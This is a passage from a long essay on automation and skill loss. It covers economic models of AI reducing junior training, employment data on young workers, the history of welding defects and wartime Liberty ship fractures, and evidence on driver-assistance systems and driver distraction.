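Once AI arrives, a junior is useful only if she can do better than it. If a novice who just beats the AI produces £40,000, nothing changes, because the firm would have started her above that level anyway. If the figure is £60,000, the firm has to teach her more before she is useful. Her training then lasts 6.9 years and is worth £416,000 to the firm. At £90,000, it lasts 2.9 years and is worth £259,000. The firm also has to pay for the partners' time, so it stops taking juniors when training is worth too little to cover that. But if AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to £180,000, the £60,000 threshold is no obstacle, because the trained lawyer again produces three times as much as the novice.

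Shorter training benefits the juniors who get it. The danger is that firms stop offering it, in which case juniors would fail to acquire skill even if they had never relied on a tool.

The result changes if juniors can pay for their training another way. Kellogg Insight mentions two options, both costly: government loans, and contracts that require juniors to stay on at lower pay after training. Universities could also train students to outperform the AI on their first day at work. This would help only if universities can teach what people now learn on the job, and Rayo suggests they concentrate on general principles.

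### How much growth could lost training cost?

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models how an economy changes when firms automate entry-level work. In his model, novices do routine tasks alongside experts and pick up tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down. When they later become experts, they use either what they learned from the best expert they met or their own idea, whichever is better. A firm that replaces its novices with machines saves money now, but the harm falls on people who would have learned from those novices decades later. Firms therefore automate more entry-level work than would be best for society.

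Ide gives a formula for the loss of annual growth, in percentage points:

loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the normal growth rate (2 per cent), a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65 per cent). T is the length of each career stage (20 years), and θ describes how widely experts differ in skill (0.5). Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks reduces annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent reduces it by about 0.35.

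Small reductions in growth add up over time. In the 30 per cent case, Ide assumes that AI first raises output by 7 per cent. The slower growth cancels this gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. He stresses that the exercise is not a forecast, and it leaves out any contribution AI makes to innovation, which could easily be larger than the loss.

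The result depends on entry-level tasks teaching people something. Some surely don't, and Ide accepts that automating those would not harm growth. The result also reverses for tools that make novices more productive without replacing them, such as software that helps them avoid mistakes. If firms invent new junior roles after 20 years, growth returns to its old rate, but the knowledge lost in the meantime still cancels the initial gain.

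In an extension of the model, experts who learned too little as novices can consult an AI "co-pilot". This makes up for part of their missing expertise, but it also gives novices less reason to learn. Employers then offer fewer apprenticeships, and young people want them less.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

People who learn for their own benefit often add to shared knowledge. A programmer who fixes a strange bug in her own system may post the solution online, where thousands of others can use it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives her the fix and she has nothing to post.

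Good decisions in the model need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared, like the principles of medicine. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Effort produces both at once, but people choose their effort only for the sake of the second, because one person's contribution to the first is negligible. AI supplies specific knowledge, so people make less effort, and the shared stock gets less new material. The stock also goes out of date as the world changes:

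1 ÷ next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ (current knowledge + new contributions) + drift

Specific facts are hard to use without general knowledge, so as general knowledge declines, effort is worth less and people put in even less of it. If AI is accurate enough, this can continue until no general knowledge is left. Everyone ends up worse off, even though the AI's advice was good and each person was right to accept it.

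The collapse can occur only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for learning falls. In the model, the burden of effort e is e^α ÷ α, and knowledge can dwindle to nothing from a low level only if α is below 1.25. At exactly 1.25, a 1 per cent fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about 4 per cent, and at lower values they cut it by more. If people respond less strongly than they do at 1.25, AI reduces general knowledge without eliminating it. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the model, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of where learning is harder to give up.

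Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has estimated this response, although the result depends on it. They also object that people may instead use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the solutions. Call-centre workers who used AI resolved issues faster, for example, but this doesn't show how they used the time they saved. If people systematically spend that time on work that adds to shared knowledge, the mechanism fails.

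The basic model rests on two other strong assumptions: that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that AI contributes no general knowledge. The second already looks doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. They relax it in an extension where AI generates some new knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level if AI's output is an imperfect substitute for human learning.

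The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that public posting there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar sites and places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may have learned less, or they may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it.

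Acemoglu and colleagues find that limiting the accuracy of AI advice could prevent a collapse. According to the Stone Center, the best policy would begin with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to rebuild public knowledge, and then cap its accuracy permanently. Kallel and El Louadi consider this remedy politically infeasible. It's hard to imagine a government telling doctors to use a worse diagnostic tool for the sake of future doctors. A much less painful remedy in the model is to get better at pooling what people learn, which always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely.

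### What has happened to young workers

The apprenticeship models predict that AI will hit junior jobs before senior ones, and payroll records fit this prediction. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which suggests that the fall in employment is concentrated among the young.

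The 19 per cent is a gap between groups, not the share of young workers in these jobs who were dismissed, and part of such a gap can come from growth in the comparison group. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, cites another study in which firms that adopted AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they hired more slowly. Those firms also promoted more of the juniors they already had. Both changes would be expected if AI had raised the level of skill a junior needs to be useful, but a firm that was cautious about hiring might look much the same.

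Lambert and Schindler propose a different cause, remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because most of the work a chatbot can do is done on a screen, so people can also do it from home. A firm whose senior staff are rarely in the office may find juniors harder to train and hire fewer of them, with or without AI. If remote work is the cause, the gap should be just as large in remote jobs that AI can't do, and small in exposed jobs that people do on site.

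On either explanation, the data measure employment rather than skill. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired has not lost a skill, and she may acquire one elsewhere. If the jobs were good training, losing them would lead to a shortage of experienced people in the 2030s, but we can't tell from this year's employment figures whether that will happen. The figures also don't show how much juniors learn from AI in their first jobs.

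### Freelancers who correct machine drafts

Freelancers are a useful comparison because clients can change what they buy from one week to the next. When clients pay a writer to correct machine drafts rather than write articles, the writer loses the practice she got from paid writing, so skill loss may follow job deskilling. *From Producing to Validating* makes this argument, drawing on an unpublished interview study, but doesn't test whether freelancers' own writing gets worse.

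As machine translation improved, agencies began sending translators machine drafts to correct and paying them less than the normal rate for this work, called post-editing. But correcting a fluent draft can take more care than translating from scratch, because the translator has to check every sentence against the original to find the mistakes.

If that is right, a low wage is poor evidence that a job needs little skill. *From Producing to Validating* cites research in which people paid less for work done with AI, even when its quality was the same, because they thought it had taken less effort. In Autor and Thompson's framework, falling pay is a sign that a job has lost expert tasks, but post-editors' pay may be falling because clients can't see their expertise. This makes it hard to infer skill from wages, especially when the output looks finished and the client has little reason to think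 that anyone needs to check it.

The wider figures on freelancers don't fit the expertise model neatly either. If AI had removed the expert tasks, pay should have fallen while more people found work. But in research the paper cites, freelancers in exposed occupations lost both contracts and earnings, and those with the best ratings did no better than the rest. A simpler explanation is that clients needed fewer freelancers. The paper predicts that things will get worse as AI agents learn to correct their own drafts, because writers who have spent years fixing machine errors will then have lost their old skill without having a new one to replace it. This prediction assumes that correcting drafts teaches people little. Bessen's weavers did learn from minding machines, although mistakes in weaving were much easier to see.

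## Welding and the flaws a good-looking joint can hide

A weaver who misses a broken thread can soon see the damage in the cloth, but a welder can leave a gap inside a joint, cover it with smooth metal and never find out, because the gap may do no harm for years. Welding is therefore a useful comparison for tools whose output looks finished. It is also useful because engineers have had about a century to deal with hidden defects, and we can see what they did.

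### What the surface conceals

In fusion welding, the welder melts the edges of two pieces of metal with a gas flame or an electric arc, and usually adds molten metal, called filler, from a rod or wire. The molten metal then cools and joins the two pieces into one. Thick plates need a groove between them, which the welder fills with one layer, or bead, on top of another, so only the last bead is visible in the finished joint.

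The joint is strong only if the filler fuses with the plates. Molten filler can set against metal that never got hot enough to melt, without joining it, a defect called lack of fusion. The bottom of the groove, or root, is especially hard to fuse, and a neat surface can hide a flaw there. Weld Australia's *Fabrication defects* explains that too low a current doesn't melt the metal deeply enough, while too high a current makes the welder move too quickly, so the molten pool bridges the root without penetrating it.

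Slag causes a similar problem. Many welding rods have a coating that melts to protect the molten metal from the air and then hardens into a crust of slag. If the welder doesn't clean the slag off before laying the next bead, it stays in the joint. Gas bubbles can also leave cavities there.

*How can lack of fusion defects be prevented?*, from the British welding research institute TWI, recommends a wide enough groove, a high current, a short arc, a moderate speed and the right gun angle to avoid lack of fusion at the sides of the groove. A customer can't tell most of these from the finished joint. According to TWI's *Weld defects/imperfections in welds*, inspectors can use a penetrating dye or magnetic particles to find flaws that reach the surface, but they need X-rays or ultrasound for anything deeper. Ultrasound is normally better at finding gaps between weld beads, because an X-ray picture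 shows where the beam passed through less metal, and a thin gap lying across the beam makes very little difference.

Welding replaced riveting in shipbuilding. A riveted seam has many separate fasteners, so if one is bad the others may carry its load. Mutch, in *The construction of a 'traditional' occupation* (2001), points out that a weld has no such reserve. Admiral Land of the US Maritime Commission, quoted in the Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), said that riveted ships needed a lot of repairs every time they docked and welded ships did not. He was defending ships that his own commission had ordered, but the saving was real. However, many of the faults in riveted ships caused leaks that showed the crew where to look, and a gap inside a weld gives no such sign.

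### Two days or an apprenticeship

Mutch's history covers Britain from 1900 to 1960. Gas welding spread just before the First World War for repairs, because the equipment was portable. Arc welding needed a good electricity supply and caught on more slowly. By the 1930s manufacturers were using welding to make new products, and engineers and employers had spent years arguing about how much skill it took.

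One engineer thought that any sensible worker with an aptitude for welding would soon learn it, and that welding firms charged too much. Another said that girls had learned the work in two days during the war. A third replied that nobody could train a welder in two months to do every type of work.

Figures from the naval dockyards suggest that they were talking about different work. Of 150 men, the dockyards rejected only two as unskilful, but considered only 30 to 40 per cent fit for new construction. The rest did minor and established jobs, which made up about 75 per cent of the output at Plymouth. So a recruit with two days' training may well have done useful work, while new construction needed people with much more training. The danger was in moving someone from minor jobs to new construction because their joints looked fine.

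The harder work took knowledge as well as a steady hand, because a welder had to understand how different metals behave, and the usual training of fitters and boilersmiths didn't cover this. Cast iron needed particular care, and engineers had so little experience of welding it that they relied on the welder's resourcefulness. Some engineers argued for a proper apprenticeship. Mutch suggests that they also stood to gain from one, since a skilled trade of welders strengthened the case for welding engineering as a separate profession. The Institute of Welding dates from 1935.

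The unions were more concerned with jobs than with training. In South Wales, the Boilermakers' Society insisted that three journeymen operate the welding lamp on ship and boiler repairs, roughly as a riveting squad would have. In 1920 it fined three members two pounds each because one of them had welded a job with only a labourer to help. When Cammell Laird built the *Fullagar*, the first all-welded merchant ship, the union got the work for riveters, platers and caulkers instead of specially trained welders. The ship was a success, so experienced metalworkers could evidently learn the new method.

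Even so, most British shipyards held back until the Second World War. New equipment was expensive, and firms had spare capacity. They also couldn't judge welders' work by eye, so they needed codes for training and certification, which took time to develop. During the war, the Institute and the Ministry of Labour set up centres that could train 5,000 welders a year, but short courses couldn't replace experience, so yards had to reorganise production for less skilled people. The argument about skill continued in 1945, when the engineering employers refused to pay all welders a single skilled rate, arguing that the work called for too many degrees of skill.

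By then welding had changed other people's jobs too. In one Sunderland yard, 31 welders replaced 22 riveting squads, each with a riveter, a holder-on, heaters and catchers. The yard also took on more platers. Overall, its workforce shrank by 31, and the average skill level rose. Caulkers, who made riveted seams watertight, lost all their shipyard work. As in Spenner's reviews of skill requirements, the effect on skill depends on whether one looks at a single trade or the whole workforce.

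### The welder as a hammer

In the United States, the American Federation of Labor (AFL) decided which workers each of its unions could represent. It ruled that the "acetylene welder" was a tool, like the hammer or the saw, and that no single trade could claim it.

This described the equipment reasonably well, since blacksmiths, plumbers, boilermakers and many others used it. But it also ruled out a separate craft union for people who welded for a living and wanted one. Columbia University's *Labor Relations in Action*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, reports that some shipyard welders complained of needing as many as six union cards. In October 1941 an independent welders' group on the West Coast went on strike for recognition as a separate craft. The metal unions conceded that one card was enough, and the strike petered out after the country entered the war.

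Mutch quotes R. D. Simonson, a historian of welding, who thought the ruling had "probably done more damage to the welding industry than any other single event". Simonson argued that without a craft union it was extremely difficult to set standards and control who qualified as a welder.

He probably exaggerated. British unions also divided welders among themselves, and certification was slow to develop there too, though the AFL played no part. American engineers could write standards without a welders' union, as the American Welding Society did when it issued its first code for welded buildings in 1928. A union might also have used its control over qualifications to limit the number of welders. In 1935 the AFL's metal trades department called for abolishing welding schools in shipyards because they were producing too many welders. The ruling may still have done some harm, because it treated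 welding as something that any metalworker did with a torch, and so gave no trade the job of deciding who could do it well.

### Novices in the wartime shipyards

American shipyards soon needed far more welders than apprenticeships could supply. *Ships for Freedom* records that the yards employed 132,000 people in December 1939 and nearly 300,000 by June 1941, with a forecast of 530,000 for September 1942.

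The best-known yards belonged to Henry Kaiser, a builder of dams and roads with no background in shipbuilding. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* describes his complex at Richmond, California. Clay Bedford, who managed the complex, recalled that perhaps 18 to 20 of his 96,000 workers were experienced shipfitters. Some kinds of arc welding took years of practice, so the yard divided and rearranged the work until months of training were enough.

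Welding is fairly easy on a flat surface, harder on a vertical one and hardest overhead. At Richmond, workers built the ships' deckhouses in sections on a moving line, and cranes turned the pieces over so that welders could keep working downwards. A semi-automatic machine welded long, straight joints. Each worker learned a few operations and never had to understand the ship as a whole.

This deskilling was deliberate, and it worked well. Liberty ships were the standard cargo ships of the war. The first took 244 days from keel laying to delivery, and by 1944 the average was about 42 days.

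Then some of the ships began to break. The *Schenectady*, a tanker from Kaiser's yard in Portland, Oregon, had just completed its sea trials when it cracked in two on the night of 16 January 1943. It was docked in still water, and the air was about −3°C. According to TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, the fracture ran through the deck and both sides, leaving the two halves hinged on the bottom plating. It started at a defective weld, where the design already concentrated the stress. In March a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbour.

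### Why the ships broke

*Weak Seams* (Tassava, 2003) reports that engineers argued that poor workmanship by novice shipyard welders had contributed to the accidents, and that engineers should have more authority over the workforce. Maritime Commission officials rejected this argument and assumed that the accidents had many causes.

In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy set up a Board of Investigation, which considered 4,694 welded merchant ships and found that 970 had suffered fractures. The U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947) blamed a combination of notches and notch-sensitive steel. A notch is any sharp corner, crack or gap where stress builds up. Notch-sensitive steel tends to crack there instead of stretching, especially when it is cold. Of 679 cases reported by May 1944, 424 happened between December and March.

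A corner in a ship's design can act as a notch, just as a bad weld can. Liberty ships were adapted from an old British steamer with a riveted hull, and their cargo hatches had square corners. *Invention & Technology* reports that about half of the serious fractures in Liberty ships started at hatch corners, and another quarter at a notch that made room for a ladder.

In a riveted hull, which the Truman Committee compared to a patchwork quilt, a crack usually stopped at the edge of the plate. A welded hull is effectively one piece of metal, so a crack could run straight through a sound weld into the next plate. Shipbuilders knew that steel of the quality used in the *Schenectady* was acceptable for riveted ships, but nobody had thought of the seams as a safeguard that welding would remove.

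A UNC Charlotte case study divides the causes more exactly, using figures from Tassava, who credits the Board. Of 2,504 fractures up to August 1945, faulty workmanship caused 25 per cent, and faulty workmanship combined with inadequate design caused another 20 per cent. The remaining 55 per cent came from designs so poor that perfect workmanship would have done little to prevent the fractures.

Design played a part in 75 per cent of the fractures and workmanship in 45 per cent, so unskilled welders were not the main cause. Even the 25 per cent in which design played no part is not a measure of inexperience, because experienced people also do bad work when they are rushed or dishonest.

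These percentages count small cracks and broken ships equally, so they don't show what caused the worst accidents. They also leave out the steel, which is central to the Board's formal conclusions. Those conclusions, reproduced in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016), contain no such percentages. The balance of causes also varied by type of ship. In tankers like the *Schenectady*, half of the fractures began in welds that were not at a weak point in the design, which makes workmanship look more important. TWI is not entirely consistent about the *Schenectady*. According to its case history, investigators cited poor welding procedures as a contributory cause and questioned the steel, while a caption in TWI's *Weld defects/imperfections* gives the principal causes as "poor design and bad workmanship".

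Good workmanship did not guarantee safety either. The tanker *Capitan* broke in two in December 1948, when the air temperature dropped by 35°F in 12 hours. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the fracture to old cracks formed when something bumped the side of the ship. In a letter published with their report, the Ship Structure Committee concluded that the design details and workmanship had met the standards of the time, and saw no reason to change the Board's conclusions.

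The number of ships that failed "severely" differs a great deal from one account to another, mostly because people drew the line in different places. For the Board's 4,694 ships, the figures are:

| What happened to the ship | Ships | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fracture | 970 | 20.7% | TWI |
| A "Class I" fracture | 127 | 2.7% | UNC Charlotte |
| Complete fracture of the main deck or bottom | 25 | 0.5% | Cushing |
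| Lost at sea after such a fracture | 8 | 0.2% | Cushing |

Class I appears to match the first of three groups in a wartime American Bureau of Shipping report described by the Truman Committee. That group included both ships that had sunk and ships with cracks long enough to make them definitely unsafe, so most of the 127 never broke apart. Wartime counts cover fewer ships. Time reported serious failures in 62 of the 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by February 1944, or about 3 per cent. The San Francisco News reported 10 among the 182 built around San Francisco Bay, a higher rate but from a small group. Structural failures killed 26 people in all.

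The remedies also suggest that welders were only part of the problem. The Maritime Commission improved their training, but it also had yards round the hatch corners and add riveted seams or reinforcing bars to stop cracks from spreading. *Invention & Technology* reports that the number of ships fracturing each month fell by more than 80 per cent. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship with the crack-stopping devices failed. Because the Commission made several changes at about the same time, we can't tell how much the better training contributed.

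### Slugging

Some welders produced hidden defects on purpose. Filling a deep groove takes a long time, and a welder who earns more for working faster can save much of that time by laying spare welding rods in the groove and running a bead over the top. This is called slugging. *TB 55-1900-201-45/1*, a US technical bulletin on ship repair, says welders have also buried cable and bolts this way. It warns that slugging leaves a serious cavity in the center of the weld, which nobody can detect from the surface.

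Slugging takes more skill than a beginner has, because the welder must lay a convincing bead over the scrap metal packed into the joint. It happens only where the defect can stay hidden and welders are rewarded for working fast.

Louis Sudhop, a union official at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, had seen the risk years earlier. In 1936 the yard was rating welders by how many feet of weld they laid each day. Sudhop, who was secretary of the independent welders' association, objected that this would tempt less capable men to do more work but do it worse, and that nobody would notice immediately. The commandant replied that he needed the counts to judge performance, and that there was some evidence welders were deliberately working slowly. Both may have been right. The yard had no other easy way to measure a welder's work, but counting feet rewarded men for working faster even if their welds were worse.

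In April 1943 the FBI arrested seven former welders from Bethlehem's shipyards on charges of sabotaging Liberty ships. The Evening Star's *Defective Welding* (1943) reports that they had admitted doing faulty work to finish faster and earn more, and that there was no sign of enemy direction. Many of the bad welds were in vital parts of the ships, and only X-rays revealed them. *Bridge Welding*, a newspaper item from that June, mentions eight welders in Baltimore, presumably in the same case. It describes welds with air spaces between the plates, so these men may have left the joints hollow instead of stuffing them with rods. Paying by the foot also encouraged a simpler fraud. *Stopping A Racket* reports that the men who counted the footage in a shipyard near Boston credited welders with work they had never done, in return for a share of the money.

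The bulletin recommends X-raying the work of anyone who turns out very high footage, which is clever because speed is easy to see even when defects aren't. The rule also catches honest welders who work too fast for the metal to fuse. But it would miss a slugger who kept to a normal pace, so *TB 55-1900-201-45/1* also calls for random X-ray or ultrasound checks and for yards to keep a record of each welder's work. A welder who slugs deliberately should be disqualified and may face prosecution.

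The bulletin also argues against cosmetic repairs. A worker can stop a leaky weld by hammering the metal closed, but the crack remains and is harder to find. The bulletin calls for such welds to be chipped out and redone.

### From the trigger to the robot

Neat welds have since become much easier to make. In older hand arc welding, the rod shortens as it melts, so the welder has to keep moving it closer to hold the arc steady. In MIG (metal inert gas) welding, a machine feeds wire through a gun when the welder pulls a trigger, and gas protects the molten metal. The welder has less to do by hand and usually no crust of slag to remove.

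Hoes (2014), in *Don't underestimate MIG welding skills*, argues that much of the difficulty has moved to setting up the machine. The welder has to choose a gas that suits the metal, balance the wire speed against the voltage, and fit rollers and guides that match the wire. For repeated work, firms can store tested settings in the machine, but welders often start from rough settings and adjust them. Hoes also thinks complicated joints take skill, because the welder has to change the angle of the gun smoothly while keeping the speed and distance constant. He appears to work for an equipment maker and gives no measurements of welders' performance, so this is only an informed opinion.

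However, a MIG welder can still produce the old defect by laying filler on metal that has not melted. The risk is greatest with short-circuit transfer, a low-heat form of the process that is popular for thin sheet. Because of this risk, the American code for structural steel, AWS D1.1, leaves short-circuit MIG off its list of standard procedures that firms may use without testing them first. Welders can normally qualify by having a test piece X-rayed, but for this process the code requires a bend test. The examiner cuts strips from the joint and bends them, which pulls open any surfaces that are touching but not fused.

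Modern codes generally set separate requirements for the method and the person. The firm writes down a procedure and shows that it produces sound metal. The welder then makes a test joint and qualifies only for similar work, so someone who has passed on flat plate can't move straight to overhead pipe. These separate requirements deal with the problem at Plymouth much better than a single label of "skilled" would.

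The codes are also based on the assumption that the skill fades. Under AWS D1.1, a qualification lapses if the welder doesn't use the process for six months. Under the international standard ISO 9606-1, a responsible person has to confirm every six months that the welder has kept doing the kind of work the test covered. These rules reflect the code writers' judgment and don't show how quickly welders lose the skill.

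Not every joint a qualified welder makes is X-rayed. AWS D1.1 requires a visual check of every weld, but X-rays or ultrasound only where the contract or the designer asks for them. Codes also allow some defects. One limit that TWI quotes allows up to 25 mm of unfused length, and less in welds shorter than 300 mm. According to the shipbuilding bulletin, there is "no simple answer" to how strict to be, since a flaw that is dangerous in a highly stressed joint may be harmless elsewhere.

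Robots first took over resistance welding, which joins sheets by passing a current through them. It suited automation from the start, and Mutch notes that it never counted as more than semi-skilled work. This is why robots spread so widely in car body plants. Robots now do a lot of arc welding too, and they hold the speed and angle of the gun more steadily than a person can. But if the parts are slightly out of place, a robot without a suitable sensor puts the bead beside the joint, and does the same to the next part. One advantage of this repetition is that cutting open a single part can expose a fault in the whole batch. ISO 14732, which covers automatic welding, requires operators to show that they can run the equipment, but not that they can weld by hand.

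### Welding and the five questions

Welding has mixed results on the five questions for comparing technologies. The first is whether defects are visible. Some are, such as cracks that reach the surface, but lack of fusion, slag and slugging usually aren't.

Welding does best on the second question, because X-rays, ultrasound and bend tests don't depend on the skill or honesty of the welder, though they do depend on the inspector. TWI makes specimens with deliberate defects in known positions so that firms can train inspectors and check their methods. The tests also have a fairly simple target, since they look for gaps, cracks and foreign matter in solid metal, whereas an app can fail in many more ways.

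The third question is how long a failure takes to show. The *Schenectady* broke within days of its trials, but according to the shipbuilding bulletin, a bad weld may hold for a long time until cold weather and stress combine. An X-ray taken the day the weld is made shortens the wait, so it can help the welder learn as well as protect the ship.

The answer to the fourth question, on training, has changed over time. Wartime recruits trained for days or months and did narrow jobs that other people had arranged for them. A certified welder today has at least passed a test on similar work, although plenty of people use a MIG welder at home without taking one.

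The last question is whether the person still does part of the task. A hand welder does, even with MIG, and gets practice from every joint, while someone who loads parts for a robot doesn't. When the robot leaves a bad weld, somebody usually has to cut it out and reweld the joint by hand, in whatever position the part is in. People in the factory do this less often as the robot gets better.

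## Driving aids, satellite navigation and autopilots

A car that steers itself on the motorway gives drivers less practice for when they have to take over, which they may have only a second or two to do. The evidence on driving is unusually good, because police record crashes, insurers record claims and researchers can put cameras in people's cars.

### What each aid leaves the driver to do

Automatic emergency braking is a backstop aid. The driver still steers, brakes and watches the road, and the system may not act for months, so she gets as much practice as she would without it. Lane-keeping assistance is also a backstop aid, because it steers only when the car reaches the edge of its lane.

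Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows down for the car in front, while the driver steers. Adding lane centring, which steers continuously, turns it into partial automation. The driver then gets no practice at steering or braking while the system is on, but has to be ready to do both. Meanwhile, she has to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people were bad at.

The difference also affects crash statistics. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, notes in a summary (IIHS, 2024) that most drivers leave backstop aids on all the time but use partial automation only occasionally. Researchers usually know what equipment a crashed car had, but not what was switched on. Emergency braking was probably on if the car had it, but researchers can't assume the same about partial automation.

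### Emergency braking and lane keeping

The largest recent studies come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data. PARTS linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. It compared crashes that an aid might prevent with crashes that the aid couldn't affect, to allow for differences in how much people drove.

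PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46 per cent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for models from 2021 to 2023. PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a reduction of 55 per cent in crashes with at least moderate injuries and 42 per cent in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The worst crashes often involve very high speeds or drunk drivers, and emergency braking may not be able to compensate for these.

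Emergency braking may make some drivers careless. But these figures already include any extra rear-end crashes they cause, so the effect must be small compared with the benefit.

Insurance claims also suggest that backstop aids work. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas in which cars with emergency braking alone had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with the largest package of aids had 39 per cent fewer. The larger packages came on newer cars with better versions of the older aids, so the extra features don't account for the whole difference. An alert for tired or distracted drivers made no visible difference.

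Aids that keep a car in its lane have a much smaller effect on crashes. In the PARTS injury study, cars with lane-keeping assistance and a lane departure warning had 5.3 per cent fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. For cars that also had lane centring, the figure was 4.4 per cent. Only the package with lane centring had a statistically significant effect on fatal and serious crashes, reducing them by 12 per cent. But the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 per cent, so this doesn't show that lane centring added any benefit.

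### How slow roads exposed a false benefit

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used crash data from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to compare Nissan Rogues that had partial automation with Rogues that had only the backstop aids. She counted rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways and similar roads, where a benefit from partial automation should be easiest to find. The cars with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes of both types.

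Then she made the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation on these roads, and below 37 mph Nissan's lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system had prevented the motorway crashes, most of the difference should have disappeared on slow roads. Instead it was larger:

| Type of crash | Motorways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
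|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Something other than the system probably explains the difference on slow roads, and it could explain the difference on motorways too. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for the gap in rear-end crashes, because a driver can see the tail lights of the car in front. People who pay extra for partial automation may also be more careful drivers.

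Cicchino knew how far each group of cars had travelled in total, but not on which roads. If owners of the system did more of their driving on motorways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the comparison would have hidden some of any real benefit on motorways. So the slow-road result is a good reason not to credit the system with the difference, but it doesn't prove that the system does nothing. In BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes.

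These were early systems, on cars built between 2013 and 2019. Newer ones may do better, but their benefit is limited because only 6 per cent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021 were rear-end or lane-departure crashes on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half their miles there, it could prevent at most 3 per cent of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

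None of this applies to driverless cars, because nobody in them has to supervise. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

### What drivers do after a few weeks

Crash records can't show whether drivers pay attention, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers and filmed them driving. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Analysts checked the video for phone use, eating, grooming and anything else that took drivers' eyes and hands away from driving.

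The volunteers were distracted more often when they used Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, than when they drove by hand. In two groups of ten drivers, distraction became more likely in the second half of the month. A third group of nine was highly distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that this group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they had the system on.

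Differences in software, training or recruitment could explain the third group's behaviour. Its software was newer than the first group's and steered more continuously. In training, the third group heard mostly about the system's benefits, while the first two heard mostly about what it could do and where it would fail. The researchers had also looked for people who drove a lot on highways when they recruited the third group.

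In an earlier analysis, ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). But this was rare to begin with, and in the 2024 study each group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 per cent of its motorway driving.

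The Tesla study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Autopilot monitored their attention with a sensor in the steering wheel. If it didn't detect the driver's hands for a while, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and stayed off for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half were in a sense false alarms, because the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

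Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders to hold the wheel rose by 26 per cent, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 per cent, because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Over the same period, drivers looked away from the road and did other things more often around the reminders, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards.

Not every study finds this. The AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) compared 30 people who owned cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance with 120 people who borrowed such cars for four weeks. When the owners used both systems, their odds of doing something else with their eyes or hands were 80 per cent higher. The borrowers were more likely to be distracted when they drove by hand. One explanation is that the borrowers were still in a "novelty" phase and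 hadn't yet learned to trust the car. But the Volvo drivers were also borrowers, and most of them had never used adaptive cruise control, yet they became distracted within the month.

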